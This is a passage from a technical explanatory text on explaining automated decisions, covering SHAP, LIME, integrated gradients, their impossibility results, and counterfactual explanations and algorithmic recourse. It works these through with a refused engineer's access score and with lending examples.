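The volume's 15 points raised the score, but they did not cause the refusal. Without them the engineer would have scored 70, and the system would still have refused her. Her employer could avoid this confusion by attributing the decision instead of the score, counting a refusal as 1 and a grant as 0. Against the all-zero baseline, the device and the hour would then get one half each, and the volume would get zero.

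She could make a worse mistake when planning what to do next. Waiting until morning would remove the unusual hour, so she might subtract its 25 points from 85, get 60, which is still a refusal, and give up. Her morning request would score 45 and be approved, because removing the hour also removes the whole 30-point interaction, half of which the Shapley list had attributed to the device.

No one has deceived her, and the shares are exact, but they divide up a score the system has already given. She wants to know how it would score a different request.

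### SHAP: estimating the shares

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of features, and p features have 2ᵖ combinations. The engineer's three features have eight combinations, while 300 features have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the calculation is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for every model.

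SHAP, the method and software that Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the shares instead. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, works as follows:

1. Choose a sample of feature combinations to keep at the person's values.
2. Fill in the remaining features with values from background data, such as past requests.
3. Submit these artificial requests to the model and record the average score for each combination.
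4. Fit a linear formula to the results, using weights that make its coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

This needs only query access and some background data. The engineer could not do it herself because she can't submit hundreds of artificial requests and see their scores, but her employer or an auditor might be able to. Faster versions exist for particular kinds of model, and some use the model's internal structure.

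The attributions depend on how the missing features are filled in. Lundberg and Lee define the value of a combination as the average score among cases that match the person on the known features. This is hard to estimate, so Kernel SHAP generally assumes that the features are independent and draws the missing values from the whole population. Researchers call these two versions conditional and interventional Shapley values, respectively. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they are the same only when the features are independent, which they usually aren't.

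Suppose the engineer's log also records whether a request came from outside the office, but the formula does not use this information. In past requests, new devices were always outside and known devices always inside, so knowing one tells you the other. The conditional version splits the device's credit equally between the two features, so location receives half the credit despite playing no part in the calculation. The interventional version gives location no credit, but it does this by scoring requests that never occur, such as one from a new device inside the office.

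The interventional version of Shapley values is safer for a person entitled to know the procedure "actually applied" to her data. The conditional version could suit an investigator who wants to know which observations predict a high score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* endorses the rule that anyone who presents Shapley values should name the version they computed. This is a modest demand, and an explanation that omits the version is hard to check.

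### LIME: a simple formula for one neighbourhood

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates an opaque one, only for cases close to the one being explained. LIME creates variations of that case by switching features off at random, then runs the opaque model to score each variation. It fits a linear formula with a limited number of features to these scores, giving more weight to variations closer to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

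LIME also needs only query access. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variations of the input to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

LIME's users have to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance. If all eight versions of the engineer's request count equally, LIME gives shares of 35, 25 and 15. If each switched-off feature divides a version's weight by four, the shares are 44, 34 and 15, and the fitted formula puts her score at 83.8 instead of 85. As the weights fall faster still, the shares approach 50, 40 and 15, the values given by removing features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME because its users make such choices by rule of thumb, which can violate local accuracy or consistency.

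LIME can also give different coefficients in two runs on the same case, because with more than a handful of features it can try only a random sample of variations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no linear formula that is faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the variations and showing the user the result, which would at least warn a reviewer of a bad fit.

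### Integrated gradients: following the path from the baseline

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is a method for neural networks. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to the actual case. At each point it measures the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly, and it adds up these effects along the way:

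IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

Here x is the person's input, b is the baseline, f is the model and α is the fraction of the path covered. For the engineer, all three features equal α at that point on the path. The gradient for the device is 20 + 30α, which averages 35 over the path. The gradient for the hour is 10 + 30α, which averages 25, and the gradient for the volume is always 15.

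These numbers equal the Shapley values because both methods split a product of two features equally. With a more complicated formula, the two methods can give different results. The calculation also includes requests from a half-new device, which cannot occur in practice.

Integrated gradients uses the model's gradients, so it usually requires full model access. The model's output must also change smoothly enough for those gradients to be useful. Neural networks generally meet this condition, but decision trees do not because their output changes in jumps.

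The method's inventors also claimed that it was unique, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts this history and restores uniqueness by requiring further properties. The choice of method therefore depends on which properties one wants, and a proof of uniqueness can't settle that for the person who was refused.

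| Method applied to the engineer's request | New device | Unusual hour | High data volume | Total | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, all-zero baseline | 35 | 25 | 15 | 75 | Query access |
| Shapley values, night-shift baseline | 50 | 0 | 15 | 65 | Query access |
| Removing one feature at a time | 50 | 40 | 15 | 105 | Query access |
| LIME, each removal cutting the weight to a quarter | 44 | 34 | 15 | 93 | Query access |
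| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 35 | 25 | 15 | 75 | Usually full model access |

### An early test on access decisions

In *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control*, Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) tried integrated gradients on a neural network that decides access without a written policy. They trained several networks and explained one, which had learned from about 11,000 records of who could do what in an artificial organisation with 4,500 users and 4,500 resources. Each user and each resource had eight attributes, stored as numerical codes. For each of four operations, the network estimated the probability that the user should have access, and the system granted access if that probability was above 0.5.

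In one example, the system allowed a user called Dave to perform an operation on a resource called projectD. Integrated gradients ranked one of Dave's attributes, umeta4, and one of the resource's, rmeta2, as the most influential. Even a perfect attribution to umeta4 explains nothing to Dave unless someone can tell him what it records. Real organisations have more meaningful labels, but a network fed with raw administrative data may still rely on fields that nobody outside the IT department recognises.

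The researchers then used the attributions to change decisions. The system had refused another user, Carol, the same operation on a different resource. When they replaced her values for two attributes that the method had rated as dominant with Dave's, the system granted her access. Changing several low-ranked attributes did not have this effect. For this pair of users, at least, the method gave high ranks to attributes that affected the decision.

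Nobi and colleagues then ran a larger test on all 4,581 requests that the system had refused for this operation. They ranked the attributes by their overall influence on 50 granted requests, then copied the values from Dave's successful request into the refused ones, starting with the top-ranked attribute. Changing that one attribute reversed only about 5 per cent of the refusals, and changing two reversed about a third. The share rose above half with further changes, but fell below 40 per cent after the sixth attribute was changed.

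If the ranking were a list of separate weights, each further change towards a successful request should have helped or at least done no harm. The drop suggests that the attributes interact. The researchers explain it by saying that some heavily altered requests fell in a different part of the data, where the network refuses access. Replacing the top-ranked attribute left about 95 per cent of the refusals unchanged, which makes it hard to give that attribute as the main reason for a refusal.

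Still, the test is a weak check on faithfulness. It used one donor request, and a different one might have produced different percentages. It also applied an average ranking from granted requests to individual refusals, which may have had other causes. The researchers did not run a matching test that changed low-ranked or random attributes across all 4,581 requests, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the ranking and how much from making each request look more like Dave's.

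Nobi and colleagues also trained a decision tree on the network's probabilities, limiting it to a depth of eight, or at most eight tests in a row before an answer. They could read a rule for Dave's access from this surrogate, beginning with his umeta0 value lying between 31 and 63. The tree shows how attributes combine, which a list of shares cannot. The researchers recommend a tree of unlimited depth for more precise rules, though it would be harder to read. Dave's rule also begins with a different attribute from the two at the top of his attribution list, so he would have two different accounts of one decision. These need not contradict each other, since the first test in a rule isn't necessarily the most influential.

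### When two methods give different reasons

Explanation methods often conflict in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two said that they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They minded when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave a feature opposite signs, but were less concerned about differences in the numbers, because the methods use different scales. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

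The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One came from COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on that dataset's seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced feature rankings that ran in opposite directions for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit applications, which had 20 features. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images when both treated patches of the picture as features.

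Some of this disagreement is harmless in principle. The engineer's 35 and 50 for the same device are correct answers to different questions. The COMPAS results partly fit this reading, because methods that do similar calculations, such as plain gradients and a smoothed version of them, tended to agree. But people who receive an explanation rarely know which question it answers, and specialists had trouble too. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose, 86 per cent of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing. Practitioners chose Kernel SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

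*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This could spare a reviewer some confusion, but it can't help with a refusal that an existing model has already produced. Two methods can also agree and both misdescribe the model. A simpler precaution is to commit to one method, version and baseline before any refusals occur. Otherwise an organisation can run several methods and send the person the list it likes best without tampering with any of them, though deliberate deception is also possible.

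### No better than guessing

The engineer's mistake about the morning is an example of a general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing when people use them to infer what a model would do if a feature changed.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score at the baseline, so the attribution looks like an itemized bill. When the model has no interactions between features, a linear method gives each feature the same share it would get if it were the only one.

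A method with both properties can still mislead, as a small example shows. Suppose data volume is now measured in gigabytes, the baseline is 0 and the engineer asks for 10. System A adds 2 points for every gigabyte. System B adds 6 points per gigabyte up to 5, then subtracts 2 points for each gigabyte above that. At 10 gigabytes both systems have added 20 points, so any complete and linear method must give volume a share of 20 in both. If she asks for 8 gigabytes instead, her score falls by 4 in system A and rises by 4 in system B, but she can't tell from the attribution which system she is dealing with.

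Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any local behaviour and any attribution. Whatever share a feature has, it could have the same share in a model where the score rises with the feature and in one where the score falls. The proof assumes that the feature can vary around the person's value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to bend between the neighbourhood and the baseline, which excludes linear models but includes neural networks of reasonable size. The proof is for continuous features, and although the researchers say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values, it does not directly cover the engineer's three yes-or-no features.

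The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but training might rarely produce them. To test this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tabular, including one of credit approvals. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and if raising the feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because they depend on how the model behaves near the input and not on a distant baseline. None of the methods did well on images.

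This is stronger evidence than the theorem alone, because nobody picked the networks to make the methods fail. But it tests attributions for only one use, predicting which way a score would move next. A developer might instead want to know how the score came to exceed the average.

If that is the question, it is better to test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that someone with query access can get a reliable answer by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs. For one test of whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90 per cent of real effects with no false alarms, if the model's output can't change too abruptly. The engineer's eight-row table is the complete version of this approach, and it would have shown her that the morning request would succeed. An employer can easily run 20,000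 queries on its own model, but an outsider may not get permission to do so.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of models that could have produced the decision. By this measure, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general. The problem extends beyond attribution, since they find counterfactual explanations uninformative about smooth functions in general.

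They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, as the engineer's case illustrates. Her shares of 35, 25 and 15 fit both the real formula and 10 + 35N + 25H + 15V, which has no interaction. If her employer could truthfully assure her that the model only adds features up, she could work out the entire formula from the shares, and her subtraction would be valid. Without an assurance about the kind of model, the shares fit far too many formulas for her to predict how her next request would be scored.

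### Credit for a feature that made no difference

A third criticism is that Shapley values do not even rank the reasons for the present decision correctly. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define a reason as a set of features that guarantees the decision when those features keep the person's values, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, so that removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one such set. In the engineer's case the only such set is the new device and the unusual hour, so the data volume is irrelevant to her refusal.

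Huang and Marques-Silva found models in which irrelevant features have Shapley values above zero, relevant features have values of zero, and irrelevant features rank above relevant ones. These faults remain when the software attributes the decision instead of the score, so the simple fix for the engineer's data volume does not always work.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features, here labelled A and B:

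| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the first row, where A is 1. Whenever A is 1, the output is 1 regardless of B, so A alone determines the result. But if all four rows are equally common, A's Shapley value is 0 and B's is 0.25.

The average output is 0.75. If we first learn that A is 1, the expected output rises to 1, a gain of 0.25. If we first learn that B is 1, it rises to 1.25, and then learning that A is 1 lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. A's gain and loss average to zero. B gains 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages 0.25.

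The arithmetic is correct, and the dispute is about what the number is for. B deserves some credit in an account of why the output differs from the average, because rows with B at 1 have higher outputs. But the ranking is backwards as an answer to "what decided my case?", which is almost certainly how a refused person will read it.

Misleading scores also occur beyond toy tables. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that yes-or-no functions with misleading rankings exist for any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives conditions under which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score, and Létoffé and colleagues describe the same fault in a continuous model, where small changes in input cause only limited changes in output. These proofs do not establish how often an organisation's fraud or login model has such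 faults. Huang and Marques-Silva found them "not at all uncommon" in the functions they tested, but those functions were small enough for exact calculation.

The critics have also proposed a repair. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the choice of v, the function that assigns a value to each combination, and not to Shapley's method of division. The replacement function gives a combination the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. For the engineer, the device and the hour then get one half each and the volume gets 0. In the two-feature example, A gets the full 1.

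Létoffé and colleagues compared this approach, in a tool called nuSHAP, with ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets. They measured how closely the two tools' rankings agreed on the leading features, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too sweeping for the iris result but fair for several of the larger datasets. A low score means that the tools differ, and it counts against SHAP only if you accept the critics' definition of relevance. For complex models, nuSHAP checks its guarantee only against a sample of cases, so the guarantee could fail for a case outside the sample.

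SHAP's many citations don't show that it is rigorous, though its defenders often point to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence that cites the method's "demonstrated effectiveness", its use in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper, and they answer that popularity can't establish rigour. Practical success deserves more weight when the user can check the result. Ribeiro and colleagues had a text classifier that was 94 per cent accurate at telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", that had nothing to do with either subject. A developer can test a lead like that by deleting the headers and retraining the model, so even an unreliable pointer is useful. The engineer can't run such a test because he or she has only the list.

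### Same data, new model, different reason

The newest objection concerns retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when some features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features can be all three of faithful (it reflects the model), stable (it survives retraining) and complete (it orders every feature without ties). They checked the proof by computer in the language Lean.

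If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either one and predict equally well. Retraining with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, can therefore reverse which feature the model relies on more. When that happens, a feature ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one of the two models.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, the researchers found unstable rankings of overall feature importance in 68 per cent. These rankings summarise many cases, so the figure is not the proportion of individual explanations that would change. The researchers also give an example of how the instability could affect individuals. A lender's model uses both annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which tend to move together. After one training run the main reason for a refusal is income, and after another it is the debt ratio,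 even though the lender has changed neither the data nor the type of model.

Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP calculates each model's Shapley values correctly. The result supports the method's defenders in that the explanation changes when the model relies on something else. It is less reassuring for an auditor who uses one model's attributions to judge whether an organisation discriminates through a substitute for a protected characteristic, because the auditor's finding could depend on the random seed.

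Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the attributions. Rankings then flip less than 1 per cent of the time, but features that the data can't separate are reported as tied. This seems a sensible way to describe what a dataset supports, but using it to explain a refusal conflicts with the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied", because only one of the models was used in the decision. An organisation could remove the conflict by basing its decisions on the average score of all the models, though it would then have to run at least 25 models for every request. The Shapley values of an averaged score are the average of the models' Shapley values, as long as the baseline is the same, so the stable explanation would also be faithful to the score used.

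## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

Unlike a list of shares, a counterfactual explanation can show the engineer which different request would have gone through. The Court of Justice suggested in CK's case that this kind of explanation could be enough.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not. In its example, a person refused a loan learns that they would have received it with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. This explanation doesn't require describing the model's inner workings. Wachter and Mittelstadt denied that the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation, but suggested that companies could provide counterfactuals anyway.

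### The nearest input with a different result

Most refusals have many counterfactuals, some of them absurd, so the method looks for the smallest change that works. Wachter and colleagues write the search as

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's data, x′ is an altered version, f is the model, y′ is the desired score and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises differing from the person's real data. The software raises λ step by step until the altered version scores close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, because one run can get stuck on an answer that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

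The result depends on how d measures distance. The researchers suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The distance measure divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between people's values and the median. A £5,000 change in income then counts for less where incomes vary widely. Measuring distance as a sum of absolute changes also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

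They tested different distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. One black student with a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28 had a below-average prediction. The researchers asked what would have made it average, and the unscaled and scaled distances gave different answers, both correct for the network. With the unscaled distance, the student would have needed to be white, with a test score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, although American grade averages normally stop at around 4. With the scaled distance, the student would also have needed to be white, but with the same grades and a test score of 33.5.

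The suggested distance does not work in the engineer's case. If fewer than half of all requests come from new devices, the median and the median absolute deviation for that feature are both 0, so the formula divides by zero. Her employer needs another scale for yes-or-no features, and the simplest option is to count how many change.

### Two true answers

The engineer's request would have gone through with either a known device (a score of 35) or a usual hour (45), but not with a normal data volume alone. If distance is the number of features changed, the device and the hour tie as the closest counterfactuals.

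Her employer could break the tie by dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Suppose one request in ten comes from a new device and one in five comes at an unusual hour. The standard deviations are then 0.3 and 0.4, so changing the device counts as 3.3 and changing the hour as 2.5. The software would recommend the smaller change, which is to come back at her usual time. At a company where people often replace their laptops and rarely work at night, it would recommend using a known device instead. The recommendation would depend on other people's habits, even though the engineer may have her old laptop in her bag and need to fix a failing database now.

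*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the same problem in lending. An extra year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of annual income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two could give the same applicant different advice. The organisation chooses the scale and can do so in its own interest. A lender can also choose the interest rate its advice aims at, and might pick the most profitable one. An employer that wants fewer night-time sessions could mention the hour and leave out the device without saying anything false.

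It would be fairer to give the engineer both answers. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, generate lists of alternatives called flipsets. Their software finds the easiest change that would reverse the decision, rules out that combination of features and searches again. In a made-up example, a refused borrower could cut five credit cards to three, reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account. Such lists can get long, and each entry reveals a little more of the model to competitors and attackers. But the engineer's list has only two single changes, and she is better placed than her employer to know which is easier.

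### Changes a person can make

A counterfactual is recourse only if the affected person can make the change and the change reverses the decision. Researchers often add other conditions. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) calls a counterfactual feasible if it leaves fixed features unchanged and respects cause and effect. It reserves the term "recourse" for feasible counterfactuals that are also close to the person's data and change few features. It treats plausibility separately, as a measure of whether the new profile looks realistic among people who get the favourable outcome.

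Ustun and colleagues build the person's limits into the search:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is the change to the person's data, +1 is the favourable decision, and A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. A(x) excludes impossible changes, such as a lower age, the loss of a doctorate already earned or a fractional number of credit cards. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features, the software either finds the easiest action that leads to the favourable decision or proves that none exists. The proof is valuable because an ordinary search can fail to find an action that exists.

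The researchers used this to check models trained on data about 30,000 credit card customers. They varied a setting that makes a model rely on fewer features. This had little effect on accuracy, but at the stricter settings some people had no recourse. For the median person who did have recourse, the smallest sufficient change rose from 20 to 39 percentiles in some feature. In a second experiment, they used other credit data and left people under 35 out of the training set. The median young adult then needed a change of 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. A developer could easily make choices like these without knowing that they affect recourse, and a better-written refusal notice would not reverse those effects.

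Features also affect one another, which a simple counterfactual ignores. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 gets only to $200,000. The usual counterfactuals are $5,000 more in savings or $25,000 more in salary. But suppose that people in this applicant's position save 30 per cent of their salary. Then a much smaller raise is enough, which the method works out in three steps:

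1. Infer the applicant's individual circumstances. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the other $2,500 of the savings came from elsewhere.
2. Apply the action, which is a raise of $10,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. Savings become 30 per cent of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. By the researchers' measure, the raise takes the applicant about half as much effort as saving the extra $5,000. They also compared the two approaches for 50 refused applicants in a German credit dataset. Advice that ignored causes required on average 39 per cent more effort for one type of model and 65 per cent more for another.

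Side effects can also make advice fail. Barocas and colleagues imagine a borrower who is told to earn more and finds a better-paid job. The lender refuses again because the new job has reset the borrower's length of employment, a factor the advice didn't mention. A side effect might help the engineer. If her registered laptop is at the office and she can't get to it until morning, using it also changes the hour of her request, which then scores 25.

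The weakness of the causal method is that someone has to specify how the features affect one another. Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations linking the features are fully known and that no hidden factor influences several of them at once. Wachter and colleagues had left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. That objection is strong for a score with hundreds of inputs. If there are only a few features, an administrator who knows practical details, such as where the laptops are kept, could catch the worst mistakes.

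### Advice that expires

Suppose the employer lowers the threshold from 60 to 40 overnight after a break-in elsewhere in the company. If the engineer was told to wait until her usual hour, her morning request scores 45 and the system refuses her again, even though she followed the advice. Using a known device would still work, because it gives her a score of 35, which is below the new threshold.

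A method that looks for the smallest change tends to find a point just across the threshold, where a small update to the model can undo the change's effect. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, proved that advice requiring a smaller change is on average at least as likely to fail as advice requiring a larger one, assuming that the model shifts randomly with no preferred direction.

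They also measured how often advice fails. They trained a model on one dataset, generated advice for the people it refused, and trained the same type of model on a second dataset. They then counted how many profiles the new model would still refuse after they were changed as advised. One pair of datasets covered bail decisions in 1978 and 1980, another covered school pupils in Jordan and Kuwait, and the third was a German credit dataset before and after corrections. The table gives the failure rates, as percentages, for advice generated by Wachter and colleagues' method.

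| Type of model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Schools, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3 | 66.0 | 3.9 |
| Random forest | 0.7 | 76.5 | 36.8 |
| Boosted trees | 0.5 | 57.1 | 23.7 |
| Support vector machine | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Small neural network | 91.4 | 50.0 | No advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1 | 30.3 | 0 |

Poor accuracy doesn't explain the failures. Both logistic regression models on the bail data were at least 94 per cent accurate, yet the second rejected nearly all the advice generated from the first. The school figures are a harsh test, since few organisations would train a model on about 130 pupils in one country and replace it with one trained on pupils in another. The other two columns cover changes closer to ordinary updates, and their figures still range from 0 to 100 per cent. Taking causes into account didn't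 solve the problem either, as a retrained random forest rejected 96 per cent of the causal advice on the credit data.

With a range this wide, an organisation can't assume that its own failure rate is low. It can measure the rate by keeping a record of the advice it has given and running the changed profiles through a new model before deploying it. This takes little computing, and it matters most where people need months to act, such as a borrower repaying a debt. The engineer will be back in the morning, so the main risk to her is a sudden change to the threshold.

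### Making advice last, and who pays for it

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which it describes as the first attempt to generate advice that remains valid when the model changes. ROAR looks for a change to the applicant's data that would still reverse the decision if the model's parameters shifted by a limited amount.

A newer method, from Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, considers all the models that would fit the data almost as well as the current one. Researchers call this group the Rashomon set, and any of its members could plausibly be the next model. In the linear case, ElliCE looks for the nearest profile x′ that satisfies

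θ̂ᵀx′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

Higher scores are better here, and t is the pass mark. The first term is the current model's score for the new profile, and θ̂ is the model's weights. The square root is the most that any model in the approximated set could lower that score. It grows with ε, the amount by which a model may fit worse than the current one, and depends on H, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. Turbal and colleagues proved that a larger ε always requires a larger change from the person.

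On a diabetes dataset, 98 per cent of ElliCE's suggestions worked for every model in a group of retrained neural networks, compared with 86 per cent of ROAR's. ElliCE's suggestions required larger changes, averaging 2.15 compared with 1.86 for ROAR. The retrained networks differed only in their random seeds, so this result doesn't show how well the suggestions would work after new data arrived. When the researchers altered the networks' weights instead of retraining them, to produce a more varied group, 98 per cent of ElliCE's suggestions still worked and only 31 per cent of ROAR's did, but ElliCE's average change rose to 3.22.

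In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) tested a change of data as part of a comparison of 27 methods. They generated advice from the old German credit data and checked it on a neural network trained on the corrected version. Among seven methods designed to be robust, 34 to 100 per cent of the advice still worked, depending on the method. LARR, the method that scored 100 per cent, found no valid advice for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. Robust advice can also be impractical. ROAR changed all seven features in the COMPAS data and all 20 in another credit dataset, so a refused applicant would have little idea where to begin.

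This burden falls unequally. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) proved in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that, for models flexible enough to fit any pattern in the training data, more durable advice has to move people towards regions where favourable outcomes dominate. Those regions usually reflect how the majority behaves, so in hiring, for example, durable advice may steer a self-taught programmer towards a formal degree. In most of the datasets they tested, more durable advice came with a bigger gap between groups in "social burden", which combines how often a group is refused with how much its members would have to do to follow the advice. In some cases, pushing for more durability kept widening the gap after the advice had stopped becoming more reliable.

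Ganesh and colleagues argue that the organisation should share the work. When it updates its system, it can train several equally good models and deploy the one under which the most earlier advice remains valid. If one person's advice has probability p of remaining valid under a randomly chosen model, the chance that it remains valid under at least one of k models is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 0.3 and five models, this is about 83 per cent. The formula covers only one person, but an organisation has to use the same model for everyone. In experiments that chose the best of 10 or 100 models for the whole group, more of the advice remained valid, especially where about half of it had worked before. Choosing among models rarely helped when advice had nearly always failed, and some people still lost out.

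A simpler remedy is to treat a counterfactual as a promise. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and her co-authors wanted the law to treat it this way, so that a borrower who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had since changed. This seems fair in lending, where the lender gave the advice and the borrower may have spent a year following it. A security team can't promise to accept a laptop that somebody later steals, but it could put an end date on its advice and promise that, until then, only new evidence about the person or the device would override it.

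### When the person can't change the deciding feature

Suppose the access score also added 30 points for anyone born abroad. One of the engineer's colleagues, who was born abroad, requests access from a new device at a usual hour, with a normal data volume. The score is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, so the system refuses. If the software searches only for changes the colleague can make, it will suggest using a known device, which lowers the score to 40. The suggestion is true and useful, but it hides the fact that someone born locally would have scored 30 and got in with the new device.

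Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals can mislead people into thinking they controlled an outcome that largely depended on something like race. The law school example avoided this because the search could change race, which revealed that the network was using it. A search restricted to features people can change gives them advice, while an unrestricted search helps them or an auditor spot possible discrimination, though it does not prove that the discrimination is unlawful. An organisation that runs only the restricted search will tend to miss such discrimination.

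Sometimes no change available to a person would reverse the decision. In the credit card data, Ustun and colleagues traced this lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with a feature for recent defaults, which would turn a permanent bar into a waiting period. A platform could do the same with a feature that records whether an account has ever triggered a fraud alert. But waiting is not always reasonable advice. In the German credit data, the ordinary counterfactual for a 32-year-old man required him to be six years older. Using a causal method, Karimi and colleagues found that he could instead apply the following year and borrow $800 less.

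The deciding feature may also be somebody else's behaviour. Imagine that a marketplace suspends a seller because her flatmate, who shares her internet connection, ran a fraudulent account. Her account would be open if he had been honest, but she can't change what he did. Karimi and colleagues have a category for features that can change but that the person can't act on directly, such as a credit score, which changes only when something else does. The seller's link to her flatmate is similar. She could break it by moving out or paying for a second connection, but that is a lot to ask of someone who has done nothing wrong. Barocas and colleagues mention a related worry that borrowers would have a reason to hide or drop their friends if lenders judged them by their friendships.

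The marketplace also can't explain the suspension fully without revealing something about the flatmate. It could at least tell the seller that the decision rests on a link to another account and that no change in her own conduct would reverse it. She would then know to ask a person to review the link and wouldn't waste time improving her delivery record.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

If the engineer's employer tells her only that her request would have been approved from a known device, she may wrongly conclude that the system always refuses new ones. The same large request from a new device would be approved during her usual hours. She also wouldn't learn that the data volume had added 15 points, which could push a later request over the threshold.

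Counterfactual explanations can be chosen to favor the features that are easiest to change. Barocas and colleagues point out that the reasons US lenders must give serve a different purpose, because they can highlight the features on which an applicant falls furthest short. A borrower with a bankruptcy and a slightly high card balance might therefore get "bankruptcy" as a principal reason and "pay off $500" as a counterfactual. The counterfactual is better for planning the next application, while the principal reason is better for objecting to the decision, especially if the bankruptcy belongs to a different person with the same name.

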